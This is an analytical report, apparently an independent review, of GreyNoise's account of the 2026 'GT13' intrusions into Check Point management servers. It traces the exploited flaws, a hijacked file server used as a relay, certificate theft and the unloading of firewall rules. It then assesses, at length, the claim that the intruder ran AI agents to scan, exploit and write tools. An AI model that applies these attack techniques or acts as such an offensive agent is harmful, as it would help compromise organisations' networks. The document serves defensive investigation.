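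CVE-2026-93616 is a plausible alternative. It was open to attack for two months with no fix available, so even carefully maintained servers could have been compromised. However, Check Point described the July attacks as few and targeted, and GT13's victims do not seem to have been few or targeted. The four flaws with no known exploitation are less likely, though Check Point may not yet have noticed attacks that used them. It did not announce the July attacks through CVE-2026-93616 until September, and may not have noticed them before then.

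GT13 may also have got in without using a flaw in the management server. A stolen administrator's password would be enough if the server's settings let the intruder connect. The intruder could also have come in through a VPN. In June 2026 attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-50751, a flaw that let them open a VPN connection through a Check Point gateway without a valid password. Once inside the network, an intruder may be able to reach a management server that is closed off from the internet. No source links that flaw to GT13.

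CVE-2026-16232 is the likeliest of these for Victim A. For the rest, the published evidence is too thin to choose.

### When the access began

GreyNoise says that GT13 had access to the Check Point servers before it took over the relay on 2 October, but the earliest evidence of access in its report is the stolen file of 20 October. That file shows only that GT13 was inside Victim A by then. For most of the other organizations, the earliest evidence is the bulk task of 26 October.

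The first file was stolen 18 days after the relay was taken over. GreyNoise reports little activity on the relay for most of that time. The published record does not rule out that GT13 broke into some or all of the Check Point servers during those days, using machines that GreyNoise was not watching.

GreyNoise may well have better evidence that it chose not to publish. It says that GT13 used 99 network addresses, all either exits of a commercial VPN service or victims' own Check Point devices. It lists about 70 of them, all VPN exits. The remaining 30 or so are presumably the victims' devices, which GreyNoise would have good reason to keep private. If one of those devices connected to the relay on 2 October, GT13 must already have controlled it. Dates inside the stolen files could show the same thing. But GreyNoise does not say that it has either kind of evidence, so "before 20 October"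 is established for Victim A, while the only support for "before 2 October" is GreyNoise's own statement.

The dates in GreyNoise's report are also slightly confusing. The summary puts "confirmed attack activity" between 17 October and 2 November, but according to a later note, GreyNoise observed attacks from 2 October. The narrative describes a lull until 19 October and no event on the 17th, although the list of addresses shows GT13 active that day. None of these is the date of a Check Point break-in. Jones nevertheless writes that the intruder had been targeting the servers "since mid-October", and ThreatRoundup advises owners to review their logs from mid-October onward. Owners who follow that advice could miss how GT13 got in, even if they find what it did later.

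If GT13 entered Victim A through the login flaw, it could have done so at almost any time in the six months before 20 October 2026. This assumes Lupovis is right that somebody was trying out one of the July flaws by 29 April. GreyNoise points out that a domain GT13 used was registered on 13 March, but this shows preparation at most.

Check Point's July count is a weak reason to favor the later part of that period. If GT13 had already held servers at 22 organizations on 22 July, "a handful of customers" would have missed most of them. That is possible, since Check Point depends on its customers' logs. But if GT13 mostly broke in after the announcement, using public code on servers that nobody had updated, the count could have been accurate at the time. None of the six addresses Check Point published in July appears in GreyNoise's list for GT13. This fits a later start or a different intruder,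 but it is weak evidence because GT13 changed addresses so often.

### Why a late fix leaves the intruder inside

A hotfix replaces the faulty code but does not undo what an intruder did before it was installed. Suppose an intruder enters Larkfield's management server through the login flaw on 1 August and Larkfield installs the hotfix on 5 August. Nobody can use the flaw on that server again, but the intruder had an administrator's rights for four days and could have created a second account, left a hidden program running or copied the certificate authority's secret key. All three would still work on 6 August, even though the server would correctly show that its software was up to date.

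GreyNoise found signs of this kind of lasting access. When the 24 servers returned the results of the bulk task on 26 October, each connected to the relay with a digital key that matched one GT13 had planted there. An error message from one server also pointed to a possible hidden program. GT13 would keep such access even if the owners installed every fix Check Point had released. GreyNoise therefore expects the intrusions to have continued after 2 November, when it could no longer see them.

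GreyNoise does not say how many of the 24 servers had the July hotfix. The flaw was still open on some of the servers at Victim A. Elsewhere, the owners may never have installed the hotfix, or may have installed it in August, after GT13 had broken in. In the second case the break-in would be harder to discover, because a check for missing updates would find nothing wrong. Rapid7 "strongly recommends" that owners look for signs of a break-in even after installing the hotfix, particularly if the server was ever reachable from the internet.

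## What GreyNoise watched the intruders do, 2 October to 2 November 2026

GreyNoise watched GT13 for a month, apparently mostly through one hijacked file server. It recorded more than 1,400 network sessions, 800 traces of commands and 1,200 files, and linked GT13 to 99 network addresses. These figures reflect how much GreyNoise could see and are a poor guide to the damage. For example, the 1,200 files include GT13's own programs as well as anything it stole, because the count covers every file that GT13 downloaded, uploaded or created. GreyNoise has published about a dozen dated events from this material, with some excerpts.

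GT13 spent the first days of October getting hold of the file server, then mostly left it alone. Nearly all the activity GreyNoise describes inside victims' networks happened between 20 and 26 October, most of it at a single organization.

### Taking over a file server, 2 to 8 October

The server ran Rejetto HFS, a program for sharing files over the web. Versions 3.0.0 to 3.2.0 had a flaw, CVE-2026-61500, that made one of the program's secret keys predictable. An outsider could exploit the flaw to pose as the administrator without a password, then run programs on the server. Intruder's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026) lists a severity of 9.3 on the newer scale and 9.8 on the older one, similar to the scores for the Check Point flaws.

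Researchers at the security company Horizon3 found this flaw with Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the company's *Proactive Security Virtual Summit*. The maker of HFS released a fix in July. In late September the researcher Alejandro Ramos published working exploit code, and Horizon3 published its own account on 30 September. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, detected exploitation attempts on 1 October, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Rejetto HFS Flaw That Enables Admin Session Forgery and RCE* (2026). GT13 took over its file server on 2 October.

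The server's owner had had at least about two months to install the fix, and GT13 could have started from someone else's published code. An AI model found the flaw, but that is not evidence that GT13 used AI, because by 2 October anyone could read how the flaw worked. VulnCheck reported small-scale reconnaissance from a single China Telecom address. No published evidence connects that activity with GT13, which hid behind a commercial VPN service. CISA added the flaw to the KEV list only on 30 November, a week after GreyNoise's report, and gave federal agencies until 3 December to fix it, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026).

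GT13 began its attack on the file server at 13:17 UTC on 2 October, and within two minutes it was sending requests as the server's administrator. GreyNoise inferred that GT13 used CVE-2026-61500, based on the pattern of the requests and the forged logins that followed. The inference looks safe, since the server lacked the fix. GreyNoise's list of addresses shows two earlier contacts, at 12:40 and 12:51, each lasting about a second. GT13 was probably checking what kind of server it had found. Its requests carried a label containing the word "research", perhaps to pass for one of the many researchers who scan the internet.

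GT13 returned the next morning and used 24 VPN addresses in about five hours. GreyNoise does not describe what GT13 did with them. On 5 October, GT13 planted a digital key on the server that would let it log in without exploiting the flaw again. On 8 October, its automation connected to the server and requested basic details, such as the amount of free disk space. GT13 then went quiet for nine days.

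### From file server to relay, 17 to 20 October

On 17 October GT13 began using six new addresses within 20 minutes, although GreyNoise describes no event for that day. At 14:53 on 19 October GT13 tried to install malware on the file server. It exploited the HFS flaw again instead of logging in with the key it had planted two weeks earlier. It instructed the server to download what GreyNoise calls an apparent "ZULT" implant, a hidden program that would have given GT13 another way to control the machine.

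The download failed. GT13 checked which programs were running, tried to reach the file again and looked at the server's network settings, but never found the problem. GreyNoise does not know why GT13 ignored its key, but mentions a fault in a system of several AI agents as one possibility.

The next morning GT13 logged in directly, presumably with the key. At 07:22 it started setting up the server to receive files without requiring a login. The first stolen file held the results of a scan of network routes, made from a captured management server at the organization GreyNoise calls Victim A. Routes are the paths that traffic can take through a network, so the results could help an intruder go further in. GT13 then installed common open-source tools for scanning networks and for using the server as a relay.

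A relay helps an intruder hide. If GT13 had attacked Larkfield, the hypothetical furniture maker, through one, the company's logs would have shown its management server exchanging data with somebody's file server, but nothing about the computers behind that file server. But using a relay also left GT13's programs and results together on a machine that GreyNoise could observe.

GT13 also changed addresses much less often once the relay was working. GreyNoise lists 69 addresses with dates, all VPN exits. GT13 had used 63 of these by the end of 19 October, while it was still struggling with the file server. It used only six more over the next two weeks, which included the whole observed intrusion at Victim A. The 99 addresses in the title of GreyNoise's post therefore mostly reflect the work on one file server and are a poor measure of the size of the attack on Check Point's customers.

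### Inside Victim A, 20 to 26 October

GreyNoise does not name Victim A or give its country or industry. GT13 already controlled at least one management server there and used the relay to get deeper into the network.

GT13 had one of the captured machines open a tunnel to the relay. A tunnel is a connection that carries other connections inside it. Because the tunnel started inside Victim A's network, GT13 could use it to reach internal machines that were closed to the internet. GT13 used the tunnel and the SmartConsole login flaw CVE-2026-16232 to run more than 100 tasks on several of Victim A's management servers.

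In these tasks, GT13 copied the internal certificate authority and the firewall database, which holds the rules and the descriptions of the network. It also issued itself a new certificate. The name it gave the file suggests that it meant to use the certificate to move on to other machines, but GreyNoise does not say whether it did.

GT13 also unloaded security policies, which removed the rules that a firewall enforces. GreyNoise writes that this "would disable the firewall", but does not say how many firewalls lost their rules, for how long, or whether anyone at Victim A noticed. This was risky for an intruder who wanted to stay hidden, because an administrator can quickly notice a firewall without rules. GT13 may have done it because the rules were blocking its own traffic.

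About 20 minutes after GreyNoise first saw GT13 use the login flaw, GT13 tried to get into another of Victim A's Check Point servers by guessing passwords. Some were common or default passwords, and others seemed to have been made up for this victim.

Just after midnight UTC on 21 October, GT13 found that a second captured Check Point server could not send its data to the relay. GT13 wrote a small program, named after that server, to collect the data through the first one. The program was designed to take passwords and other credentials, the certificate authority's files and the firewall configuration. GreyNoise's account includes few other cases where GT13 met an unexpected obstacle and built a tool to get around it.

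GT13 spent most of the next nine hours trying to get from the Check Point servers into the rest of the network. It scanned for machines from about 03:00 to 06:30, tried exploits against several servers until about 11:30, and then tried usernames and passwords on various machines. Many of these names and passwords were also connected with Victim A. GreyNoise cannot tell whether GT13 knew them or was guessing. It may have taken some from the Check Point servers, since the program from the night before was designed to steal credentials.

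The targets were sensible and included remote-access equipment from Citrix and Ivanti, the VMware software that manages an organization's virtual machines, Microsoft Exchange mail servers, Oracle databases and several domain controllers. Domain controllers determine who may log in to a Windows network, so control of one would have given GT13 power over ordinary computers and accounts as well as firewalls.

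Many of the flaws GT13 tried were old. The Hacker News lists flaws in the Citrix, Ivanti, VMware and Microsoft products with CVE numbers from 2020 to 2024. Jones names a different Citrix flaw, numbered in 2025, and GT13 may have tried both. Organizations that kept these products up to date would have been safe from flaws that old. Many organizations update their internal systems less promptly than the ones that face the internet, and GT13 was probably counting on this.

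GreyNoise describes all of this as probing and attempts, and does not report that any of it worked. On the published evidence, GT13 had firm control of Check Point servers at Victim A and was trying to get beyond them. It may have succeeded later in the week. GreyNoise gives no dated event at Victim A between midday on 21 October and the early hours of 26 October, but GT13's addresses remained in use and GreyNoise says there was too much activity to describe in full. GreyNoise counted at least 30 of GT13's programs, many of which did little more than help or start others.

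### One task on 24 servers, 26 October

At 02:17 UTC on 26 October, the relay received results from 24 management servers, which gave GreyNoise a wider view of GT13's activity. GT13 had sent each server the same task, apparently to issue new certificates. GreyNoise did not see GT13 send the task, so it must have come from another part of GT13's infrastructure. Each server returned a text file, and the files were in numerical order of the servers' addresses, which suggests that a program was working through a list.

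Every file contained error messages. The task had failed on all 24 servers, and GreyNoise saw no second attempt. The failed task is still the main evidence for the size of the campaign, because GreyNoise otherwise had detailed evidence of an intrusion at only one organization. GreyNoise also used the addresses in the files to identify many of the victims and warn them, directly or through governments.

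The 24 servers belonged to 22 organizations, and Victim A accounts for the difference. GreyNoise describes the servers as "those belonging to Victim A and 21 other victim assets". Both totals are right only if each of those 21 servers belonged to a different organization and Victim A had the other three, though GreyNoise does not say this explicitly.

GreyNoise is right to say "at least" 22 organizations, because GT13 may have held servers that it left out of this task. The addresses are slight evidence of this. If the 30 addresses that GreyNoise left off its list all belong to victims' Check Point devices, there are six more addresses than the 24 servers. But the extra six could be gateways, second addresses for the same servers, or further VPN exits.

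GreyNoise says the victims had "assets in" 17 countries or territories: nine in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Austria, Poland, Bulgaria and Greece), seven in Asia and the Pacific (India, Thailand, Vietnam, South Korea, Hong Kong, China and Australia), and the United States. A victim can have assets in several countries, so the list does not show where the 24 servers were. GreyNoise also names seven sectors: financial services, energy, government, transportation, mining, engineering and manufacturing. It does not say how many victims were in each.

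### What the failed task proves

If Larkfield was one of the 21 other organizations, the published evidence about it consists of one text file containing the address of its management server and an error message.

The error in that file came from an attempt to carry out GT13's task on Larkfield's server, so the file would prove that GT13 could get the server to act on its instructions, even if the task then failed. The server also used GT13's digital key to deliver the file to the relay. GT13 had put the public half of the key pair on the relay, and a sender needed the matching private half to log in.

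GreyNoise concludes that each of the 24 servers held a copy of the private key. GT13 could instead have kept the key on its own computer and passed the connection through the server, but it would still have needed control of the server. A connection made with the key is much better evidence of control than a failed login or a scan, which would show only that GT13 was interested in Larkfield.

Larkfield would not learn from the file how GT13 got in or how long it had been there. Larkfield would also have some doubt about how complete GT13's control was, because GreyNoise does not say why the task failed. GT13 may have lacked the necessary rights on some of the servers, or the task may have contained a mistake. A mistake seems more likely to me, since the task also failed at Victim A, where GT13 had apparently already issued a certificate.

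One of the 24 files contained an error message about a problem loading a hidden file, which the server was set to load automatically whenever it started a program. Intruders sometimes use this arrangement to keep malware running, and GreyNoise says that it "may indicate an implant on the device". Nobody has published an examination of the hidden file. If it was an implant, the loading problem means it may not have been working properly. It could also have belonged to a different intruder. GreyNoise reports no similar message from the other 23 devices.

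### Whether GT13 stole data from all 24

In its summary, GreyNoise says that the relay held "command results and data stolen from 24 distinct" management servers, but its detailed account does not show that GT13 stole data from all 24. The account describes the copying of firewall databases and certificate authority files at Victim A. For the other 21 organizations, it describes only the output of the failed task.

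The sentence in the summary can still be accurate if GreyNoise was counting command results and stolen data together, since the relay held one or the other from all 24 servers. But some coverage has taken it to mean that data was stolen from every server. The Hacker News writes of "exfiltrating data from 24 previously compromised" servers. ThreatRoundup opens with an intruder copying firewall databases and certificate authority files from servers at 22 organizations, and applies the qualifier "at least one case" only to the unloading of policies.

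GreyNoise has publicly described theft on this scale from only one organization, but GT13 could well have taken the same files from the other 21. It controlled their servers and had other infrastructure that GreyNoise could not see. If Larkfield were among the 21, it would be wise to assume that GT13 had copied its firewall rules and its certificate authority's secret key, and to replace the certificates.

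### Guarding the relay, 2 November

After the certificate task failed, GT13's activity dropped again for about a week. By early November other intruders had found the file server and were scanning it and trying to abuse it.

At 02:28 UTC on 2 November, GT13 checked whether the relay was vulnerable to CVE-2026-98432, a flaw in the Linux operating system. It then used Linux's built-in firewall to block traffic that might trigger the flaw. The server's owner had neglected this security maintenance, and GT13 did it to keep other intruders off the machine it had hijacked. GreyNoise does not mention whether GT13 also closed the HFS flaw it had used to get in.

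This small episode suggests that GT13 still valued the relay and expected to keep using it. GreyNoise recorded the last attack activity at 03:19, less than an hour after the check, and does not explain why its observations stopped then.

The timing of the activity is a weak clue to who was behind it. GreyNoise saw no hands-on-keyboard activity between about 17:00 and 00:19 UTC, and none in the hour from 05:00. In Vietnam, seven hours ahead of UTC, that would mean a break from midnight until about 07:20 and another in the hour from noon. Whoever registered a domain that GT13 used also gave a Vietnamese city as the location. But anyone can enter a false location, and an intruder can work at any hour. GreyNoise gives the time-zone evidence little weight and says it does not know GT13's motive or country of origin.

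GreyNoise's list also shows GT13 using VPN addresses during the quiet hours, at 00:11 on 6 October and 23:50 on 19 October. If GreyNoise is right that nobody was typing at those times, that activity was automated.

### When the observed activity began

GreyNoise gives two start dates, 17 October in its summary and 2 October in its timeline. They most likely refer to different activity. The summary is about the campaign against Check Point servers, and on 2 October GT13 was attacking a file server that ran different software. GreyNoise may hold unpublished evidence from 17 October about the Check Point servers, such as a connection from a victim's device.

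The date may also come from the list of addresses, where GT13 reappears on 17 October after a nine-day gap, or it may be left over from an earlier draft.

Press reports repeat both dates. The Hacker News gives 17 October as the start of confirmed activity and then describes the takeover of the file server in early October. ThreatRoundup gives 17 October in its opening paragraph and 2 October in its longer summary.

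## GreyNoise's case for AI tooling, 23 November 2026

GreyNoise makes its case for AI in three short passages of its post. In the summary, it says it believes GT13 used language models and agents, "like most modern attacks", to scan for flaws, exploit them, develop tools and interact automatically with captured machines. In the timeline, it suggests AI as a possible reason for one odd event on 19 October. In its closing notes, it suspects that GT13 has "a mature AI-enabled offensive apparatus". It believes this apparatus includes separate agentic harnesses and systems that turn flaws into working attacks, look for vulnerable machines and break into them automatically. GT13 could then use the captured machines as relays or treat them as its real targets.

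The notes also say that GreyNoise suspects "some of the foibles in the timeline reflect agentic offensive operations". They don't say which foibles.

GreyNoise never writes that it found or observed an AI agent. ThreatRoundup describes the claim as an unconfirmed assessment, which seems fair. GreyNoise also gives no level of confidence for the claim, although it sometimes does for others. For example, in a post about attacks on video recorders in Ukraine, it rated one address's link to the attacks "low confidence".

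GreyNoise suspects that the AI-enabled apparatus exists, but believes that it has separate parts for separate jobs. The second claim can't be more likely than the first, because it includes it, so GreyNoise probably did not choose the verbs carefully enough for them to mark different levels of confidence. The contrast with its PaperCut report is more informative. There GreyNoise wrote that the intruder "used hundreds of AI Agents", and it named the harness and the developer of the model.

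### A general belief about attackers

"Like most modern attacks" is a claim about other people's attacks. If it is true, one could conclude that GT13 probably used AI without looking at any traces. The belief is reasonable, given how many hackers now write their tools with AI, but GreyNoise offers no count to support it, and its own recent posts are mixed. It attributes the PaperCut campaign to agents, and it suspects that a language model wrote the tools of an intruder who stole more than 18,000 records from a Western government. Its post about someone who captured at least 143 devices in 34 countries to sell their internet bandwidth does not mention AI, though that intruder may have used it without leaving any sign.

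"Used AI" can also mean anything from asking a chatbot to tidy up a script to running many agents that break into servers.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. If 70 percent of intruders like GT13 use a language model for something, the odds that a given intruder did so are 7 to 3. If an investigator then finds a trace that is twice as likely to appear when the intruder used AI, the odds double to 14 to 3, or about 82 percent. But if only 20 percent of such intruders run agents that carry out the break-in, the odds start at 1 to 4, and a trace that is twice as likely with such agents raises them to 2 to 4, or 33 percent.

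The general belief alone is therefore nearly enough to make it likely that GT13 used a model somewhere. It supports the claim that GT13 has several agentic harnesses with different jobs much less. That claim depends on the traces in this case, and GreyNoise explicitly connects few of them with AI.

| What GreyNoise saw | Does GreyNoise connect it with AI? |
|---|---|
| Automated scan and break-in at the file server, 2 October | Indirectly: it calls the process automated, and the process resembles the agentic systems it describes in its notes |
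| Login key planted on 5 October and left unused for two weeks | Yes, as one possibility |
| Old way in used again on 19 October | Yes, as part of the same remark |
| At least 30 scripts, some made for one victim | Only through its general belief that GT13 used AI for "tool development" |
| One task sent to 24 servers, 26 October | No: it infers "an automation" |
| Quick repair of the relay, 2 November | No: it only remarks on the speed |

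### The file server

On 2 October GT13 attacked the file server 37 minutes after first contacting it, and soon had control. If GreyNoise is right about separate systems, one agent may have found the server and queued it, and another may have picked it up half an hour later. But a person could also have reviewed scan results and then started an ordinary program. The break-in involved a calculation that nobody would do by hand, so GT13 had to use some kind of program in either case. Criminals were running software that finds and takes over machines by itself long before language models could write code.

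GT13 did not need AI to exploit the file server flaw or the Check Point login flaw either, because working code for both was already public. According to KBY Technologies' *Check Point CVE-2026-16232*, Check Point's threat intelligence director told The Hacker News that the activity involved no new vulnerability or technique.

In the activity GreyNoise saw, GT13 was not especially quick to exploit new flaws. In a post about its AI benchmark, GreyNoise wrote that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk "from days to minutes". But GreyNoise first saw GT13 use the Check Point flaw 90 days after the fix, and many of the other flaws GT13 tried were years old. GT13 was faster with the file server, which it attacked within days of exploit code being published, but a person could also have done this.

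After planting its login key on 5 October, GT13 hardly touched the server for two weeks. An automated system might collect machines and leave them unused until it needed them, but so might a person who was busy elsewhere. The PaperCut case suggests that such delays are weak evidence for or against the use of AI. GreyNoise found gaps of several days in that case between the first break-in and control of a victim's Windows network, and attributed them to the intruder's inaction. Once the intruder put the agents to work, they were fast, and where they gained that control, it took them between five and 144 minutes.

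GreyNoise specifically suggests an AI explanation for only one event, that of 19 October. GT13 had a key that would have let it log in directly, but it broke in through the old flaw again. "We don't know why", GreyNoise writes, adding in brackets that it was "possibly a problem with the multi-agent architecture".

This could easily happen in a system of several agents. One agent might plant the key and record it. Two weeks later, another agent might be assigned to install malware, with instructions that include the old way in but not the note about the key.

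People can have the same problem. If one team member planted the key and another returned to the server, the second may not have known about it. The key may also have been on a computer that the operator was not using that day. An even simpler explanation is that GT13 had a script that always broke in through the flaw first, even if a key was in place. GT13's automation had already used the file server's flawed software to check on the machine on 8 October, three days after GT13 planted the key, which fits this explanation well.

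GT13's troubleshooting after the failed malware download could be better evidence of AI tooling, because an ordinary script usually can't troubleshoot, but the steps it took were as natural for a person as for an AI agent.

GreyNoise does not give a time for each step, but its list of VPN addresses gives a rough timeline. GT13 started the attempt at 14:53 and used two new addresses within about ten seconds. The list shows no more new addresses until 15:09, and then 15 in less than six minutes. GT13 often dropped one in the same second that it picked up the next, so software was clearly changing the addresses. That software could have been a group of agents working in parallel or one program routing its requests through different VPN exits.

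The 15-minute pause fits a person coming back to see whether the malware had arrived better than it fits an agent, although an agent could have been waiting for a scheduled check. One address remained in use across the pause, so GT13 may not have been idle. GT13 then seems to have mostly given up until the next morning. A capable agent told to get the malware running would probably have tried for longer than 20 minutes, unless somebody had set it a limit.

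### Scripts, the failed task and the repair

GT13's many small scripts could be the work of an AI agent. Agents often write a new program for each job because that is quicker for them than understanding and changing an old one. Three of GT13's scripts tried usernames and passwords on machines in Victim A's network, which may be a sign of this habit. But a person in a hurry also writes many small scripts, and people have been making password lists out of company names for decades.

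The best candidate for an AI-written tool is the script that GT13 made on 21 October to collect data from a server that could not reach the relay. GT13 appeared on a new VPN address at 00:20 UTC and launched the script at 00:34. A language model could have written it in well under a minute, but a competent programmer could also have written it in those 14 minutes, since it mostly called programs that GT13 already had. GT13 may also have started on it the day before.

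The intruder who stole from the Western government worked much faster. GreyNoise counted at least 17 variations of that intruder's scripts in 36 minutes, all attempts to get past the same server's defenses. The wording of the code also changed between versions of a tool while its function stayed much the same. GreyNoise wrote that rewriting code like that is "generally a waste of time for a human", but takes no extra work when a model generates the whole program again. GreyNoise said only that it suspected a language model, and that it had not identified any specific AI tool.

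For GT13, GreyNoise makes no such argument from the code. It does not mention pointless rewriting, unusual comments or invented details, although it had the scripts and published excerpts from seven of them. This omission counts a little against the suggestion that AI wrote the tools, because such features would have been obvious evidence to include in the post. GreyNoise may still have seen them and left them out to save space.

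The certificate task of 26 October is poor evidence that GT13 used AI. Sending one instruction to a list of 24 servers in order is one of the first things programmers learn to automate. GT13's apparent failure to try again is slight evidence against AI, because an AI agent would normally read the 24 error messages, change something and try again within minutes. However, GT13 had sent the task from a machine that GreyNoise could not see, so it may have tried again through a different relay.

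GreyNoise remarks that the commands GT13 used to try to protect the relay from a Linux flaw on 2 November "happened quickly". An AI agent could have recognized the danger and chosen a remedy by itself, but a person who had prepared the commands beforehand or pasted them from published advice would have been just as quick. Blocking the traffic was a sensible choice, because fully repairing the operating system usually requires a restart, which the server's owner might notice. That choice takes some knowledge of Linux, but either a person or a model could have made it.

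The foibles are also hard to reconcile with the mature apparatus that GreyNoise suspects. GT13 forgot or ignored its key, failed to install its malware and sent out a task that failed 24 times. If both speed and clumsiness count as evidence of AI, almost any intrusion would look like the work of agents.

Mistakes can be good evidence of AI use when people rarely make them, like the nonexistent code collection in the Sysdig case. GreyNoise describes no such mistake for GT13. Forgetting a key and failing to fix a download are ordinary human mistakes.

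### People at the keyboard

GreyNoise acknowledges evidence of people at work in the same sentence as its belief about AI: "Though we observed hands-on-keyboard activity". It does not explain how it recognized this activity. An AI agent using a command line also enters a command, waits for the result and enters another, so it can leave records similar to a person's. Typing errors and uneven pauses would suggest a person, but GreyNoise mentions neither.

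The daily quiet hours, from about 17:00 to 00:19 UTC and again from 05:00 to 06:00, are somewhat better evidence. GreyNoise says they would suit a workday in UTC+7 or UTC+8 but does "not put much weight" on this.

The caution is justified. The active period lasts more than 16 and a half hours, from about 07:20 to midnight in UTC+7 or from 08:20 to 01:00 in UTC+8. That is far longer than one person's normal workday, although it could reflect several people or one person who kept irregular hours. The start time may also rest on very few mornings, because GreyNoise's list shows GT13 taking up new VPN addresses around then on only two days, 6 and 21 October. The two time zones include Vietnam, Thailand, China, the Philippines, Western Australia and parts of Russia and Indonesia. An intruder somewhere else could have chosen those hours because Victim A's staff were asleep for some of them.

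GT13 may have had a weekly pattern too. It began or stopped using a listed VPN address on 12 different days, none of them a Sunday. Five Sundays fell between 2 October and 2 November, so if the 12 days had been random, the chance of missing every Sunday would have been about one in ten. GT13 did work on two Saturdays, and it may have worked on Sunday 25 October, which fell within a long stretch on a single address. Regular Sundays off would suggest a human schedule, since software doesn't need days off, but the evidence is thin.

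None of this is strong evidence against the use of agents, because agents usually work when someone tells them to. Suppose a person asks an agent at nine in the morning to find a way from Larkfield's management server to its payroll system. The person answers its questions during the day, leaves it running over lunch and shuts it down at ten at night. Larkfield's logs would show a busy day and a quiet night, as they would if the person had typed every command.

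Something similar may have happened at Victim A on 21 October. GreyNoise dates GT13's broad scanning of the network from 02:56 to 06:34 UTC, a period that includes the hour in which GreyNoise never saw hands-on activity. That hour begins at noon in Vietnam, so GT13's operator may have gone to lunch while the scan continued. An agent could have been running the scan, but scanning programs can also run for hours unattended.

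The VPN addresses suggest that GT13 worked in two different ways. Until 19 October it changed addresses constantly, sometimes every few seconds. From 20 October it used six addresses, one at a time, mostly for hours or days each. An automated system may have captured the file server before a person took over for the work inside Victim A. The pattern would also fit a handover from a team that collects machines to a team that uses them. The cause could also be purely technical. Each short request to the file server's web pages could travel through a different VPN exit, while a direct login needs a steady connection. GT13 began logging in directly on 20 October, and that alone might have ended the constant changes.

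The most natural version of GreyNoise's theory is probably a mix of people and agents, which would resemble the PaperCut campaign and the espionage operation that Anthropic reported. A person would choose the targets and take over when something interesting or difficult came up, while agents would do the scanning, write the small scripts and perhaps carry out some of the attacks. This fits nearly everything in the post, but it would also fit nearly anything else GT13 might have done, since the slow and typed activity can be attributed to the person and the rest to the agents. The fit is therefore only weak evidence for agents over a person with ordinary scripts.

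### No known group, and a domain from March

GreyNoise does not connect GT13 with any known group, motive or country. It had more evidence about the intruders in its other recent cases. It described the PaperCut intruder as a likely Russian speaker, and it suspected that the intruder who stole from the Western government spoke Chinese, partly because the scripts contained many comments in Chinese. It does not say what language GT13 used.

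The lack of a known group also makes it harder to tell whether AI was used. Analysts have no earlier record of GT13's work to compare with its work in October, so they can't look for a change that would suggest AI use, such as a jump from one tool a week to ten. Nobody outside GT13 knows how many people are involved either, so explanations that depend on several operators or separate teams remain possible.

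GreyNoise found one older trace, the internet domain from which GT13 tried to download its malware on 19 October. The domain was first registered on 13 March 2026, 203 days before the attack on the file server. GreyNoise takes this as evidence that the infrastructure was "long established" before GreyNoise saw GT13. That is likely, though GT13 could have registered the domain for another purpose or acquired it from someone else.

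The March registration date is more than four months before Check Point disclosed the login flaw. If GT13 did register the domain then, it was probably preparing for intrusions in general and chose its targets later. This would support the word "mature" in GreyNoise's description but not "AI-enabled", because ordinary criminals also register domains months in advance.

The registration gave the owner's location as Hai Phong, Vietnam. GreyNoise notes that this matches the UTC+7 working hours but says the match "may be" a coincidence. An intruder could have faked both the location and the hours, and the hours do not rule out much of Asia.

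### What GreyNoise has not published

The post contains no prompts, transcripts of an agent's sessions or notes that an agent wrote for itself. It does not name a model, harness or AI company. GreyNoise does not say that it recovered any part of the agentic systems it describes, or that it asked an AI provider to search its records for GT13's activity. The published case for AI therefore depends entirely on traces that GT13 left on other people's machines.

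GreyNoise may have a much stronger case than the one it published. It says it recorded too much to describe in full, and it had good reason to keep some details private because it was still working with governments to warn the victims. Its analysts could read all of GT13's scripts and see the order in which GT13 wrote them. They had also recently investigated the PaperCut campaign, where they could see agents at work, and they may have recognized the same habits in GT13 without being able to prove the connection. An experienced analyst's suspicion is some evidence even when the analyst doesn't give reasons.

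However, GreyNoise was also warning victims in the PaperCut case, and it still named the harness and the model's developer. If it had found equally direct evidence about GT13, it would probably have said so, or at least used a stronger verb than "believe". The most likely explanation is that it has many more traces of the kind it described and nothing from inside GT13's own systems.

Those traces might still be enough to show that an agent was working live. GT13 spent most of 21 October trying one machine after another inside Victim A, and many of its attempts must have failed. GreyNoise could measure how long GT13 took to respond to each error and check whether the next command made sense. Fast, sensible responses for hours would point to an agent, and GreyNoise could publish the intervals without identifying the victims.

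## Responses from Check Point, governments and the press since 23 November 2026

By the time GreyNoise published its report on 23 November, it had warned "many" of the 22 organizations, some directly and others through governments. It was also sharing information with CERTs, the emergency response teams that many countries run to help organizations under attack. GreyNoise does not name the victims or say how many it had yet to warn.

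Finding the owners may have been slow, because a server's network address often identifies only the internet provider. Governments can sometimes make the provider name the customer who was using the address, but private firms usually can't.

If Larkfield, the hypothetical furniture maker, were a victim that GreyNoise could not identify, it could still search its logs for the addresses and domains that GreyNoise published. A match would be a good reason to investigate but would not prove an intrusion, because other customers of the same VPN service use the same addresses.

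Finding no match in GreyNoise's list would prove very little, because the list leaves out the address of the relay server, where Larkfield's management server would have sent its file on 26 October. GreyNoise does not explain the omission. It may have wanted to protect the owner of the hijacked machine, or to hide its own source if the machine was a decoy.

### Check Point's reply

Check Point told BleepingComputer that the attackers had used the SmartConsole login flaw. According to KBY Technologies, Check Point's threat intelligence director told The Hacker News that the activity involved a flaw the company had already disclosed and that patches were available. KBY Technologies calls this fair but "also the uncomfortable point", because an intruder was still using the flaw in October, three months after the fix.

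The reply is useful to customers who never installed the hotfix, but much less so to those whose servers GT13 had already entered, since the hotfix would not remove GT13. Check Point's standing advice for this flaw, which dates from July, is to install the fix, limit Trusted Clients, put the management server behind a firewall and allow connections only from trusted addresses.

### The separate attacks on gateways

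Check Point had been more forthcoming about a different set of attacks earlier in November. IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026) says that security vendors seldom describe an intrusion through their own product in such detail.

These attacks began on 30 October and targeted gateways. The attackers got in through a web portal that staff use to connect remotely, using two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind the portal. A fix for both flaws had been available for about a week. The attackers then used a third, previously unknown flaw, CVE-2026-123039, to turn limited access into full control of the gateway.

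The attackers installed a hidden program built for Check Point devices on the captured gateways. Antipov (2026) writes in *Ещё не поставили Jumbo Hotfix* that the program survived restarts, collected the gateway's configuration and could interfere with the firewall's logs. The attackers then moved from the gateways to a VMware server and wiped its files. IntelFusions reports that they left a politically themed note.

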